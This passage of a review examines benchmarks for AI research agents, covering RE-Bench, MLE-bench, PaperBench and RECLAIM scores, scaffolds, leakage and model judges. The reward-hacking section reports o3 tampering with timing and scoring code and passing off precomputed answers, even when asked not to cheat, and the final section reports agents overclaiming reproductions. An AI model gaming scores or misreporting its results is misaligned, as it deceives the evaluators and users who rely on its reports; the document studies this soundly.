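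METR's later runs, scored as pass or fail, also show newer models doing better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects the results from logs that METR released with its work on time horizons, a measure based partly on these tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version passed in 9 per cent of runs, o3 in 19 per cent, GPT-5 in 38 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97 per cent. Opus 4.6 passes so often that these pass rates can't show whether another model is better.

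Newer models on the list don't always pass more often, however. GPT-5.3-Codex passed in only 25 per cent of runs, fewer than the older GPT-5. Pass rates also can't be converted into normalised scores, since a run that barely passes counts the same as one that far exceeds the pass mark, and the list includes no human attempts.

Other developers use their own tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists internal research tasks that include writing kernels, forecasting time series, training a language model and applying reinforcement learning to a four-legged robot. These tasks overlap with RE-Bench in subject, but the scores aren't interchangeable.

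No published study has repeated RE-Bench's human baseline. Google DeepMind reused the original human results, and a table in *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, still gives the baseline as 61 experts with eight hours each. Current agents have therefore not been compared like for like with experts recruited today. The original results are still a fair record of what those experts could do, but an expert in 2026 would probably work with a coding agent, and a new study would have to decide whether to allow that.

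Contamination may also have raised the newer models' scores, because METR published the environments, the expert data and the agents' trajectories in 2024, before developers trained those models.

### Reward hacking on the same tasks

Some high scores came from cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that an early version of o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4 per cent). On HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, it tried to cheat in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent).

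The cheating was concentrated in three environments. It occurred in all 21 runs of Optimize LLM Foundry, 12 of 28 runs of the Rust task and 6 of 24 runs of Optimize a Kernel. Broadly, the agent tampered with the timing or scoring code, or obtained an answer in advance and passed it off as fast work. METR did not count the restricted-architecture task. Agents often used forbidden operations there, but it was unclear whether they were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten the rule.

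METR suggests several reasons for the gap between the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, the agent could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may also have given the agent the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them in a different scaffold.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran Optimize LLM Foundry 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often the first response contained a plan to cheat. The original prompt produced such a plan in 80 per cent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent, and with a request to use only methods the designer had likely intended, it was 95 per cent. With only 20 runs per prompt, these differences may be chance, but no prompt brought the rate below 70 per cent. Misunderstanding the user's intention doesn't explain the plans, because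 when METR showed o3 one of them and asked whether it followed that intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

How much cheating evaluators catch matters when comparing agents with human experts, because undetected cheating can inflate the agents' scores. METR excludes successful cheating from the scores it reports, but acknowledges that it may miss some. In one set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, it found three cases by inspecting unusually high scores and four by using a language-model monitor, with only two cases in common.

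A missed case can inflate scores substantially under these scoring rules. If a fake one-second runtime on Optimize LLM Foundry replaced a score of 1 with 4.9, the average over five tasks would rise by almost 0.8. Even if only one of 24 runs contained the fake, it would appear in about half of the best-of-16 samples drawn from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most striking single result, a drop in runtime to 47 seconds, came from the same task. It is entirely plausible that honest engineering produced this result, but Google DeepMind doesn't report whether anyone inspected the script for shortcuts.

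METR knows of only one human participant who cheated in a similar way, despite the financial incentive. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions.

The problem continued after o3. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in the instructions or scoring, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate substantially. The tests didn't use RE-Bench, so they don't provide a newer cheating rate for it.

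### Objections to the comparison

Seven tasks is a very small sample, and Google DeepMind used only five. More runs reduce the noise within each task, but they don't show whether the agent would do as well on other tasks. If the average still covers five tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 0.23 over its predecessor could come entirely from a 1.15-point improvement on one of them.

The main reason for using a narrow set of tasks is the expert time that a human baseline requires. METR's baseline took 568 hours, with about ten attempts per task, and a similar baseline for the 75 competitions in MLE-bench would take around 6,000 hours. Limiting the tasks allowed METR to compare agents and experts directly under controlled conditions, which seems sensible for a first experiment. However, the results are a weaker basis for ranking two models that differ by a few tenths of a point.

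Another complaint about RE-Bench is that the experts were new to the code. Researchers in a company work on a codebase for months and know which ideas their colleagues have already tried. Each expert spent part of the eight hours learning things an employee would already know, so RE-Bench probably understates what an established team can do. The agents were new to the code too, but they read much faster, and unfamiliarity slows a person down more. The objection is strongest at two hours, where the agents' lead was largest, and much weaker at 32 hours, where the experts won in 2024 despite the handicap.

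The objection I find hardest to answer is that every RE-Bench task has a clear goal and almost all of them return a score within minutes, while much of research has neither. Reinforcement learning also works best with clear goals and quick feedback, so developers can train agents on similar tasks, and agents may improve faster on those than on other research. One participant in the forum discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed in 2025 that ability on well-defined tasks would grow about twice as fast as ability on realistic ones, but another participant immediately asked what the guess was based on.

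Google DeepMind argues that a model that does badly on RE-Bench is unlikely to speed up AI research much, because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do. A high score is little evidence that a model would speed it up. The argument is less reassuring with each new model, now that the average score has passed the reference solutions.

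## What do Kaggle medals measure, and how much do scaffold and model each contribute?

METR needed 568 hours of expert work to compare agents with people on seven tasks. Using past Kaggle competitions takes less expert work, because the site keeps every team's final ranking. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests agents on 75 of these competitions and calculates where they would have placed.

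To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They excluded those organised by Kaggle users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75 that resemble the daily work of machine-learning engineers. The problems include predicting taxi fares, outlining structures in images of kidney tissue and predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. They estimate that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could reach a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38 and more than ten hours for 15. The 22 easiest make up MLE-bench Lite.

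The agent receives a description and the data, and submits a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. By default, an agent has 24 hours and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. A checking program reports whether the file is valid, but not how well it scores. The agent must train a model to produce the predictions rather than write down answers it remembers, and it may not look up solutions online.

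### What earns a medal

Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals by rank, with thresholds that depend on how many teams took part. MLE-bench applies these rules to all 75 of its competitions, including some that never awarded medals.

| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
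| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

The headline figure, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. It depends on the number of teams in the competition as well as on the quality of the solution. An agent that beats 85 per cent of the human teams would come 14th among 90 teams and earn silver. Among 500 teams it would come 75th and earn bronze. Among 1,500 it would come 225th and earn nothing, because bronze stops at 150th place.

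The thresholds give medals to between 10 and 40 per cent of teams, and many of the teams that enter hardly try. An agent's medal rate cannot be compared directly with that share, so a rate of 60 per cent does not show that the agent is better than most serious competitors. People choose which competitions to enter, often spend weeks or months on one, and can submit several times a day and see a public score each time. The agent has a single day and sees no score.

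Other differences favour the agent. It works on old problems with recent models and software libraries, and its underlying model may have been trained on the winners' explanations of their solutions. It also competes against a fixed ranking, whereas a person entering today would face rivals with the same tools. Finally, the agent's score and the human scores usually come from different test data. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions scored similarly on both, but a small shift can still matter where teams' scores are close.

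Chan and colleagues point out that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions. This is partly because few people enter that many. They also note that their best agent averaged seven gold medals, when five are enough for Kaggle's Grandmaster title, but they qualify this comparison with most of the caveats above.

### The record since 2024

That best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, the tree search over scripts described earlier. It earned a medal in 16.9 per cent of attempts, or 17.1 per cent in the revised figures on the public leaderboard. In May 2025 AIRA-dojo, Meta's earlier research agent, reached 31.6 per cent with o3. The best entry reached 48.4 per cent that November and 59.6 per cent by the end of December.

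By April 2026 an entry called Disarray led with 77.8 per cent. It combined four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leaderboard marks it as using known leakage of test answers. The best entries without that mark, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both had 61.3 per cent. The leaderboard relies on entrants to declare leakage, so a missing mark is weak evidence that an agent didn't use leaked answers.

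The leaderboard has paused new submissions to keep results fair and comparable, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), so later models have appeared only in separate studies. In the tests by Du and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol earned medals in 77.3 per cent of the 22 Lite competitions, slightly below the 80.3 per cent that MLEvolve had reached on the same set with the older Gemini 3 Pro. These easy competitions may no longer separate strong systems.

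### The leaderboard as a natural experiment

Some leaderboard entries share a model and differ in scaffold, or the other way round. The table lists the most useful groups.

| Held constant | What varied | Medal rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 24 hours | Scaffold: MLAB, OpenHands, AIDE | 1.6, 4.9, 8.6 |
| AIDE, 24 hours | Model: Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview | 3.3, 7.6, 8.6, 17.1 |
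| o1-preview, 24 hours | Scaffold: AIDE, R&D-Agent | 17.1, 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | Scaffold: ML-Master, InternAgent | 29.3, 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 or 24 hours | Scaffold: MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0, Famou-Agent, MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, Famou-Agent 2.0 | 38.7, 43.6, 44.0, 59.6 |
| PiEvolve, mostly on Gemini 3 Pro | Time: 12 hours, 24 hours | 52.0, 61.3 |

The GPT-4o comparison is the best controlled, because Chan and colleagues ran all three scaffolds themselves under the same conditions. AIDE, which its developers built for Kaggle competitions, did more than five times as well as MLAB, the general agent from MLAgentBench. However, MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions told them to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE keeps asking the model for improvements until time runs out or it has 500 scripts. Part of its lead may therefore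 come from working longer rather than from its tree search.

With AIDE held constant, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview doubled the medal rate. Extra attempts had about the same effect. Chan and colleagues measured this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts earns a medal. If an agent has made *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them earned medals, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

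where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent with 2 medals in 16 attempts has a 12.5 per cent chance with one attempt and a 77 per cent chance with eight. Averaged over all competitions, GPT-4o with six attempts scored 17.0 per cent, almost exactly what o1-preview scored with one. But pass@*k* counts a success whenever any attempt would have earned a medal, and a real agent has to decide which attempt to submit without seeing the test scores.

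The Gemini 2.5 Pro entries are 21 points apart, but the scaffold may not explain the whole gap, because the lowest entry ran for only 12 hours. The two versions of Famou-Agent make a better comparison, since both ran for 24 hours, and they differ by 16 points. They are dated eleven weeks apart, and in that time the developers may have found better general methods or adapted the agent to these particular competitions. Chan and colleagues supply seven extra competitions for development so that nobody has to tune on the 75, but there is no way to tell from the leaderboard who kept to them. The leaderboard also doesn't list how many GPUs an entry used, how many attempts it ran in parallel or how much text its model produced.

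PiEvolve gained 9 points from another 12 hours, more than the gap between some rival scaffolds. GPT-4o had gained much less from extra resources. Its medal rate in AIDE rose from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent when it had 100 hours instead of 24. Adding a second graphics processor made no clear difference, and neither did running without one. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two processors and found no attempt to use the second.

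### Varying one part at a time

A controlled experiment can avoid most of these problems. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports one that used AIRA-dojo to combine different sets of operators with greedy, Monte Carlo tree and evolutionary search.

Performance depended on the combination of operators and search policy. *ScienceFlow* summarises the result as showing that more advanced search policies brought only marginal benefits with AIDE's operators. This makes sense because a policy can choose only among the scripts that the operators produce. If the operators all tend to suggest the same kind of small change, a better policy can improve the results only slightly.

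The choice of model also affected the medal rate. *MARS*, a 2026 paper on another research agent, reran AIRA-dojo with two models in the same environment, apparently on the 15 hardest competitions. It reports a medal rate of 20.0 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro.

Each of AIDE's operators is a single request to a model, which can't run the code it writes. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (1 October 2026), Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé asked whether elaborate scaffolds, which they call harnesses, still help when the model can run its code. They used about 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of them of medium difficulty. Each run had one A100 graphics processor, and the researchers ran the models, all open-weight, on their own machines.

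The study first compared two ways of producing one solution within six hours. In one, the model wrote a complete script in a single reply and received the error message if the script crashed. In the other, the model worked in a coding agent where it could inspect the data, run tests and edit files. For strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, switching from the single reply to the coding agent produced the largest improvement in the study.

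They then chained such sessions together for 24 hours under four search rules. One always continued from the latest solution, one continued from the best, one gave a bonus to neglected solutions, and one started afresh each time. With GLM 5.2, the final submissions beat 64.2 to 66.9 per cent of human entries on average, and no rule was significantly better than another.

Removing the search rule worked better. Brilliantov and colleagues gave the model one session of the full 24 hours, with tools for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. If the model stopped early, it received a short prompt to continue. This agent, Malena, had a medal rate of 59.4 per cent, which was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points above the four search rules, and all of these differences were statistically significant.

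Adding more agents didn't help. On 14 competitions chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard, Malena alone scored 55.7 per cent. Encouraging it to delegate work to sub-agents gave 45.2 per cent, and running three copies in parallel gave 52.4, though neither difference was clearly more than chance. When the three copies could also message one another, the rate fell significantly, to 33.3 per cent. Sharing one graphics processor may have slowed these copies down, but the three that couldn't communicate shared one too.

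### Malena against published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds on the same hardware. Arbor has a coordinator that keeps a tree of ideas and has other agents test them. AiScientist (not The AI Scientist) keeps its history in log files and can start sub-agents. MLEvolve searches a tree of scripts using single requests to the model. ScienceFlow runs several workers that explore.

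| Scaffold | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 17.8 | 44.4 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Arbor | not run | 50.0 | 45.8 | 60.0 |
| AiScientist | 20.0 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 52.2 |
| MLEvolve | 22.2 | 26.7 | 39.2 | 50.0 |
| ScienceFlow | not run | 34.4 | 24.4 | not run |

The figures are medal rates in per cent on 30 competitions. No other scaffold had a significantly higher medal rate than Malena with any model. The researchers conclude that nearly all of the gain comes from the model and letting it run code.

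The scaffold still matters a great deal. With the Malena scaffold held constant, changing the model raises the medal rate from 17.8 to 62.5 per cent. Changing the scaffold while keeping GLM 5.2 raises it nearly as much, from 24.4 to 62.5 per cent. However, the experiment undermines the belief that a more elaborate scaffold makes a strong model better, since some scaffold components appear to reduce performance.

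A scaffold's effect also depends on the model, so neither contributes a fixed number of points. With Gemma, the smallest model compared, MLEvolve's submissions beat an average of 42.9 per cent of human entries, while Malena's beat 32.4 per cent. With the larger models, Malena did better. A hand-written search procedure may make up for abilities that only stronger models have.

Malena is the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. They repaired several faults in the other scaffolds and report the settings they tried. One trial shows how much a comparison can depend on a single setting. When DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned at its maximum length inside MLEvolve, the agent finished an average of 18.5 scripts per run and earned no medals on ten competitions. At a medium setting, it finished 62.8 scripts per run and earned medals in 25 per cent of runs. The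 scripts were about as likely to contain bugs at both settings, so the longer reasoning had mostly used up time. The researchers kept the medium setting for the main comparison.

Over the same number of hours, a Malena run with GLM 5.2 cost an estimated $12 in model use, compared with $2 for AiScientist, because Malena works in one long session and sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. The graphics processor cost more than the model use in either case, at $24 to $85 a day.

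The single processor also limits the conclusion. AIRA2 gives each of its eight agents a separate processor. On almost the same 30 competitions, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that it beat 81.5 per cent of human entries on average after 24 hours, and 83.1 per cent after 72. Malena's best result was 72.8 per cent. AIRA2 also ran on Gemini models that Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test, so its lead could come from the model, the hardware or the scaffold. But a scaffold that coordinates eight processors might well be useful even if it wouldn't help on one.

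The logs give some idea of what work earns the medals. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, Malena settled on its basic design within the first 17 saved versions. In the other 63, it modified that design by swapping in different image networks, raising the resolution, adjusting the threshold for unknown whales and combining models. Late in their runs, Malena and AiScientist turned more to combining models and, at times, to tricks popular on Kaggle, such as pseudo-labelling, in which a model's predictions on unlabelled data become extra training examples. MLEvolve's mix of techniques stayed roughly the same after the first tenth of a run.

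### Choosing what to submit

An agent can find a medal-winning solution but submit a different one, because it chooses by validation score, which may not match the hidden test score. Brilliantov and colleagues measured how much this lowers agents' scores by comparing the submission each agent chose with the best one it had produced.

Independent attempts lost the most when submissions were chosen by validation score. Their best submissions beat 71.0 per cent of human entries on average, almost the same as 71.2 per cent for Malena's best. But the submissions chosen by validation score beat only 64.2 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for Malena. The independent attempts therefore found equally good solutions but fell behind in selecting which ones to submit.

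Differences in how well agents choose their final submission explain part of the gap between published scaffolds. With Kimi K3, Malena's medal rate was 10 points higher than MLEvolve's when each agent chose its own submission, but only about 2 points higher when each agent's best submission counted. With GLM 5.2, the lead shrank from 23 points to 15, so submission choice explains only about a third of that lead.

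Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that validation scores from separate sessions aren't comparable because each session splits the data differently. A session with an easy split gets a high score and is selected. Malena uses the same split for most of its work. In a separate test, giving all sessions a common starting solution and validation method cut the average loss from 5.4 percentage points to 2.0. But it also made the best solutions worse, so the chosen submissions didn't improve.

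A validation score can also be wrong in a way that choosing a different submission would not fix. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that had to forecast the electricity use and production of Estonian customers with solar panels. In the test, recent measurements arrived two days late, but the agent's model relied on measurements from two hours earlier, which were available in its training data. The model's average error was 29 in validation and 234 in the test.

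Another run received advice drawn from earlier forecasting competitions, none of which involved energy. The advice included a rule to use only information that would have been available when the forecast was made. This run's validation error was slightly higher, at 32, but its test error was 57.

That run was part of a larger experiment in which Jin and colleagues had an agent read the winning solutions of 148 competitions and condense them into written advice, at a cost of $903. They gave the advice to a research agent on 12 other competitions, keeping the model, tools and 12-hour limit the same. They scored each run from 0 for the worst run on a task to 1 for the best. The average score rose from 0.302 to 0.676, which they report as a 123.9 per cent gain. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale depends on the runs themselves, but scores improved on all 12 tasks and significantly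 on 11. On a leaderboard, a gain like this would count as the result of a better scaffold, although it comes entirely from knowledge about Kaggle.

### Leaks, crowded rankings and memory

Such knowledge becomes leakage if it comes from the competition being tested. Some agents search the web while they work and could find the winning solution. Others consult a library built in advance. Jin and colleagues found that papers describing these agents, including MLEvolve's, typically don't report whether the builders left the test competitions out of the library. Excluding those competitions by name isn't always enough. For example, the second edition of one mathematics competition has a description that builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal solutions reuses the first winner's code. In their own experiment, Jin and colleagues therefore used only competitions that the test tasks couldn't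 have influenced.

Eleven of MLE-bench's 75 competitions also have known defects, and in four of them the files given to the agent reveal test answers. In the kidney competition, the test folder contained the outlines the agent was supposed to draw. A competition on locating smartphones included a log from the reference receiver, from which an agent could read the true positions. A gesture-recognition competition supplied labelled test samples, and in a competition about requests for free pizza, one column revealed whether the request succeeded.

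These four leaks alone can't explain Disarray's lead, because four competitions are worth 5.3 points of medal rate and Disarray was 16.4 points ahead of the best unmarked entries. It also combined several models, and it may have used undocumented leaks.

Three other competitions have so little difference between the top score and the median that an agent can win or lose a medal through a tiny change in its predictions, or through chance differences between the new test set and the original. All three are in MLE-bench Lite, the version researchers use most readily to save money. Lite also includes the pizza task and a task with missing columns in its sample file, so five of its 22 tasks are defective.

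Contamination of the underlying model is harder to detect. Chan and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to the text of each competition's page and its most popular discussion posts, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. They found no correlation between these probabilities and the agent's score. When they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin, the medal rate fell only from 8.5 to 8.4 per cent. These tests covered a single model from 2024, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for later ones.

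Brilliantov and colleagues checked whether the programs behind Malena's much stronger results contained copied code. They compared these programs with 1,350 human solutions and calculated how much of the smaller file in each pair also appeared in the larger one. None of the 924,750 pairs passed their threshold for suspicion, and the overlap was lower than between unrelated human solutions. This is good evidence against copying, but a model could still have a subtler advantage if it had learned what kind of network won a competition and wrote new code for it.

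### Percentiles and harder problems

OpenAI put off fixing the defective competitions because changes would have invalidated existing leaderboard entries. It later responded with MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems and scores agents by percentile (the share of human entries they beat) instead of by medals.

Percentiles remove the sudden steps in the medal table. The agent in the earlier example would score 85 in all three competitions, where the medal table gave it silver, bronze and nothing. Switching to percentiles can also change which agent looks better. With Gemma, Malena earned medals in 7.9 per cent more of the competitions than independent attempts did, but its average percentile was 4.0 points lower, and both differences were significant. Even with percentiles, a negligible improvement can move an agent up hundreds of places when hundreds of teams have nearly the same score.

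High medal rates also haven't carried over to every kind of problem. Agents did poorly on ReX-MLE, a benchmark of medical-imaging problems, and their results on the medical-imaging competitions in MLE-bench vary. Brilliantov and colleagues sorted their 30 competitions into four groups by difficulty for agents. Detecting eye disease and outlining kidney structures were in the second-easiest group, while outlining organs in abdominal scans was in the hardest. An average over many competitions is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do in one specialised field.

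Brilliantov and colleagues also ran three of the scaffolds on 40 tasks from NatureBench, where an agent must beat the published result of a recent paper from *Nature* or one of its sister journals. Malena did so in 21.7 per cent of runs with GLM 5.2 and 26.7 per cent with Kimi K3. AiScientist came close to Malena with both models, while MLEvolve succeeded in 10.8 and 11.7 per cent of runs. Unlike on MLE-bench, agents could check their test score as often as they liked. But the target was harder, because they had to beat the best published result, while a bronze medal can require only a place in the top 40 per cent.

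## Can agents reproduce a published paper from its text?

To reproduce a paper, an agent has to carry out the authors' method and arrive at their result, whereas in a Kaggle competition it can use any method that scores well. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce papers without the authors' code.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the Spotlight and Oral presentations at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. It excludes papers that need several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify unclear points. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code or other people's replications. The PaperBench researchers searched the logs of all 646 runs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 runs.

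The agent has to write all the code itself and include a script, `reproduce.sh`, that regenerates the results. After the attempt ends, the evaluators copy the code to a fresh machine and run the script. This separates results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. The evaluators allowed each script 12 hours, but the scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests the agents left out most of the experiments.

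### How the rubric turns a paper into a score

Marking one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours. To make grading manageable, Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric, a tree that divides the reproduction into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 leaves, each specific enough for an expert to check within 15 minutes. The agent doesn't see the rubric. There are three types of leaf:

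- **Code Development** leaves check whether the code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution** leaves check whether the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- **Result Match** leaves check whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Each leaf requirement scores 1 or 0. Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to others under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the top of the tree is the Replication Score.

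A hypothetical rubric for a paper that introduces a new learning-rate schedule has two branches, "the schedules work as described" with weight 1 and "the comparison has been repeated" with weight 2.

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules | The code implements the new schedule | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Schedules | The code implements the old schedule | Code | 1 | 1 |
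| Comparison | The code trains the same model with both | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison | The script completes all the training runs | Execution | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison | The new schedule gives a lower loss | Result | 2 | 0 |

The first branch scores 1. The second scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. The total is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 67 per cent, even though the agent failed to reproduce the paper's finding. PaperBench is designed to give partial credit so that scores can rise gradually as agents improve. Only 566 of the real leaves, about 7 per cent, check results, although their weights can make them count for more than that share.

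### The scores of 2025

Starace and colleagues gave each agent 12 hours, one A10 graphics processor and a simple ReAct scaffold, BasicAgent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 21.0 per cent. Most of the other models stopped early with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then tried IterativeAgent, which has no command for ending the task and prompts the model to take one small step at a time.

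| Agent | Total (%) | Code (%) | Execution (%) | Results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers only | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

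The new scaffold nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, perhaps because its prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Tripling o1's time added only 1.6 points. The agents earned almost all their points for code they had barely run, so a score of 21 per cent did not mean an agent had reproduced a fifth of the papers' results.

For the human comparison, eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these ended at 24 hours, so the main comparison covered three papers. The human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent on those papers after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The agent was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. RE-Bench had shown the same pattern a few months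 earlier.

The gap between humans and o1 is hard to measure precisely from three papers. The human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average, and the participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Even so, the human attempts earned only 8.9 per cent of the credit for matching results. A perfect score would take an expert much longer than two days.

### When nobody runs the code

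A full evaluation is expensive, so Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the Code Development leaves and never runs the code. The agent in the invented example would score 100 per cent on it instead of 67. o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev and 24.4 per cent on the full benchmark. Across o1's attempts, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

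High scores often come from this easier variant. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, a 2025 paper, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.3 per cent using PaperCoder, a scaffold made for reproducing papers, and a library of tested code from related papers. Without the library, it scored 52.2 per cent. Both figures are for Code-Dev, cover only five papers and use the best of three attempts, so neither shows that an agent can reproduce most of a paper's results.

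*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested a coding agent on 150 new tasks based on 15 PaperBench papers. The agent met 57.4 per cent of the requirements, but in addition to the paper it had the authors' code, which PaperBench forbids.

Starace and colleagues also warned that contamination could inflate later models' scores, since the original code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online.

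### How reliable is the judge?

Grading thousands of leaves by hand would be impractical, so PaperBench uses a language model, o3-mini, as the judge. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the files don't fit in its context window, it ranks them and reads at most ten.

To test the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judge's decisions with their own. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most of the judge's passes are correct and the judge finds most of the leaves that should pass. The judge scored 0.83, while random guessing scored 0.49. It cost about $66 per attempt. Using o1 as the judge raised the score only to 0.84 but raised the cost to $830. The researchers estimated that an expert would cost $1,200.

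The judge's score varies by type of leaf, from 0.94 on Result Match to 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. It is therefore least reliable on the leaves that earned agents nearly all their points, which are also the only ones in Code-Dev. This isn't surprising, since comparing two numbers is easier than noticing a subtle mistake in code that looks right. The judge may also miss a relevant file outside the ten it reads, and it can reach a different decision if it grades the same work twice. Starace and colleagues didn't test it on submissions designed to fool it.

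*RECLAIM*, a later benchmark (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The judge traces each reported number back to the program that produced it, and writes its own scoring scripts where the records are unclear. Across 396 runs, its verdicts on whether a run had reproduced the paper agreed with those of human graders at an F1 score of 0.82. Only one person graded each run, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

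### With and without the authors' code

CORE-Bench tests a more limited skill. Agents are given a paper's code and data, and must install the software, run the right programs and report the results. Its creators included only papers whose code they could get to work. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark.

*RECLAIM* shows how much harder the task becomes as the authors release less. It covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper the researchers chose one target in advance, the cheapest experiment that still supports the central claim. In one case, the agent has to reach an accuracy of about 79.42 per cent at classifying satellite images. The best of the four models they tested overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced

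- 14 of 34 papers (41 per cent) when the authors had released code, data and trained models;
- 9 of 33 (27 per cent) when it had to train the model itself;
- 4 of 33 (12 per cent) when it had to write the code from the paper.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better in the last group, succeeding on 5 of 33 papers. All four models together succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts without the authors' code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost and gave each model only one attempt per paper, so the results are not an upper limit for agents in 2026.

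The best agent failed on more than half the *RECLAIM* papers with everything available, although CORE-Bench is close to solved. *RECLAIM* is harder partly because CORE-Bench leaves out papers whose code doesn't run. *RECLAIM* also doesn't tell the agent which settings produced the target result, and the agent has to get the software working on a different kind of computer from the one the authors used.

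More computing time probably wouldn't have helped much, since failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of their allowance. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against a published figure before they started a run that needed a lot of computing.

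The agents also misjudged their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the judge credited them with 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when the judge credited it with 27.

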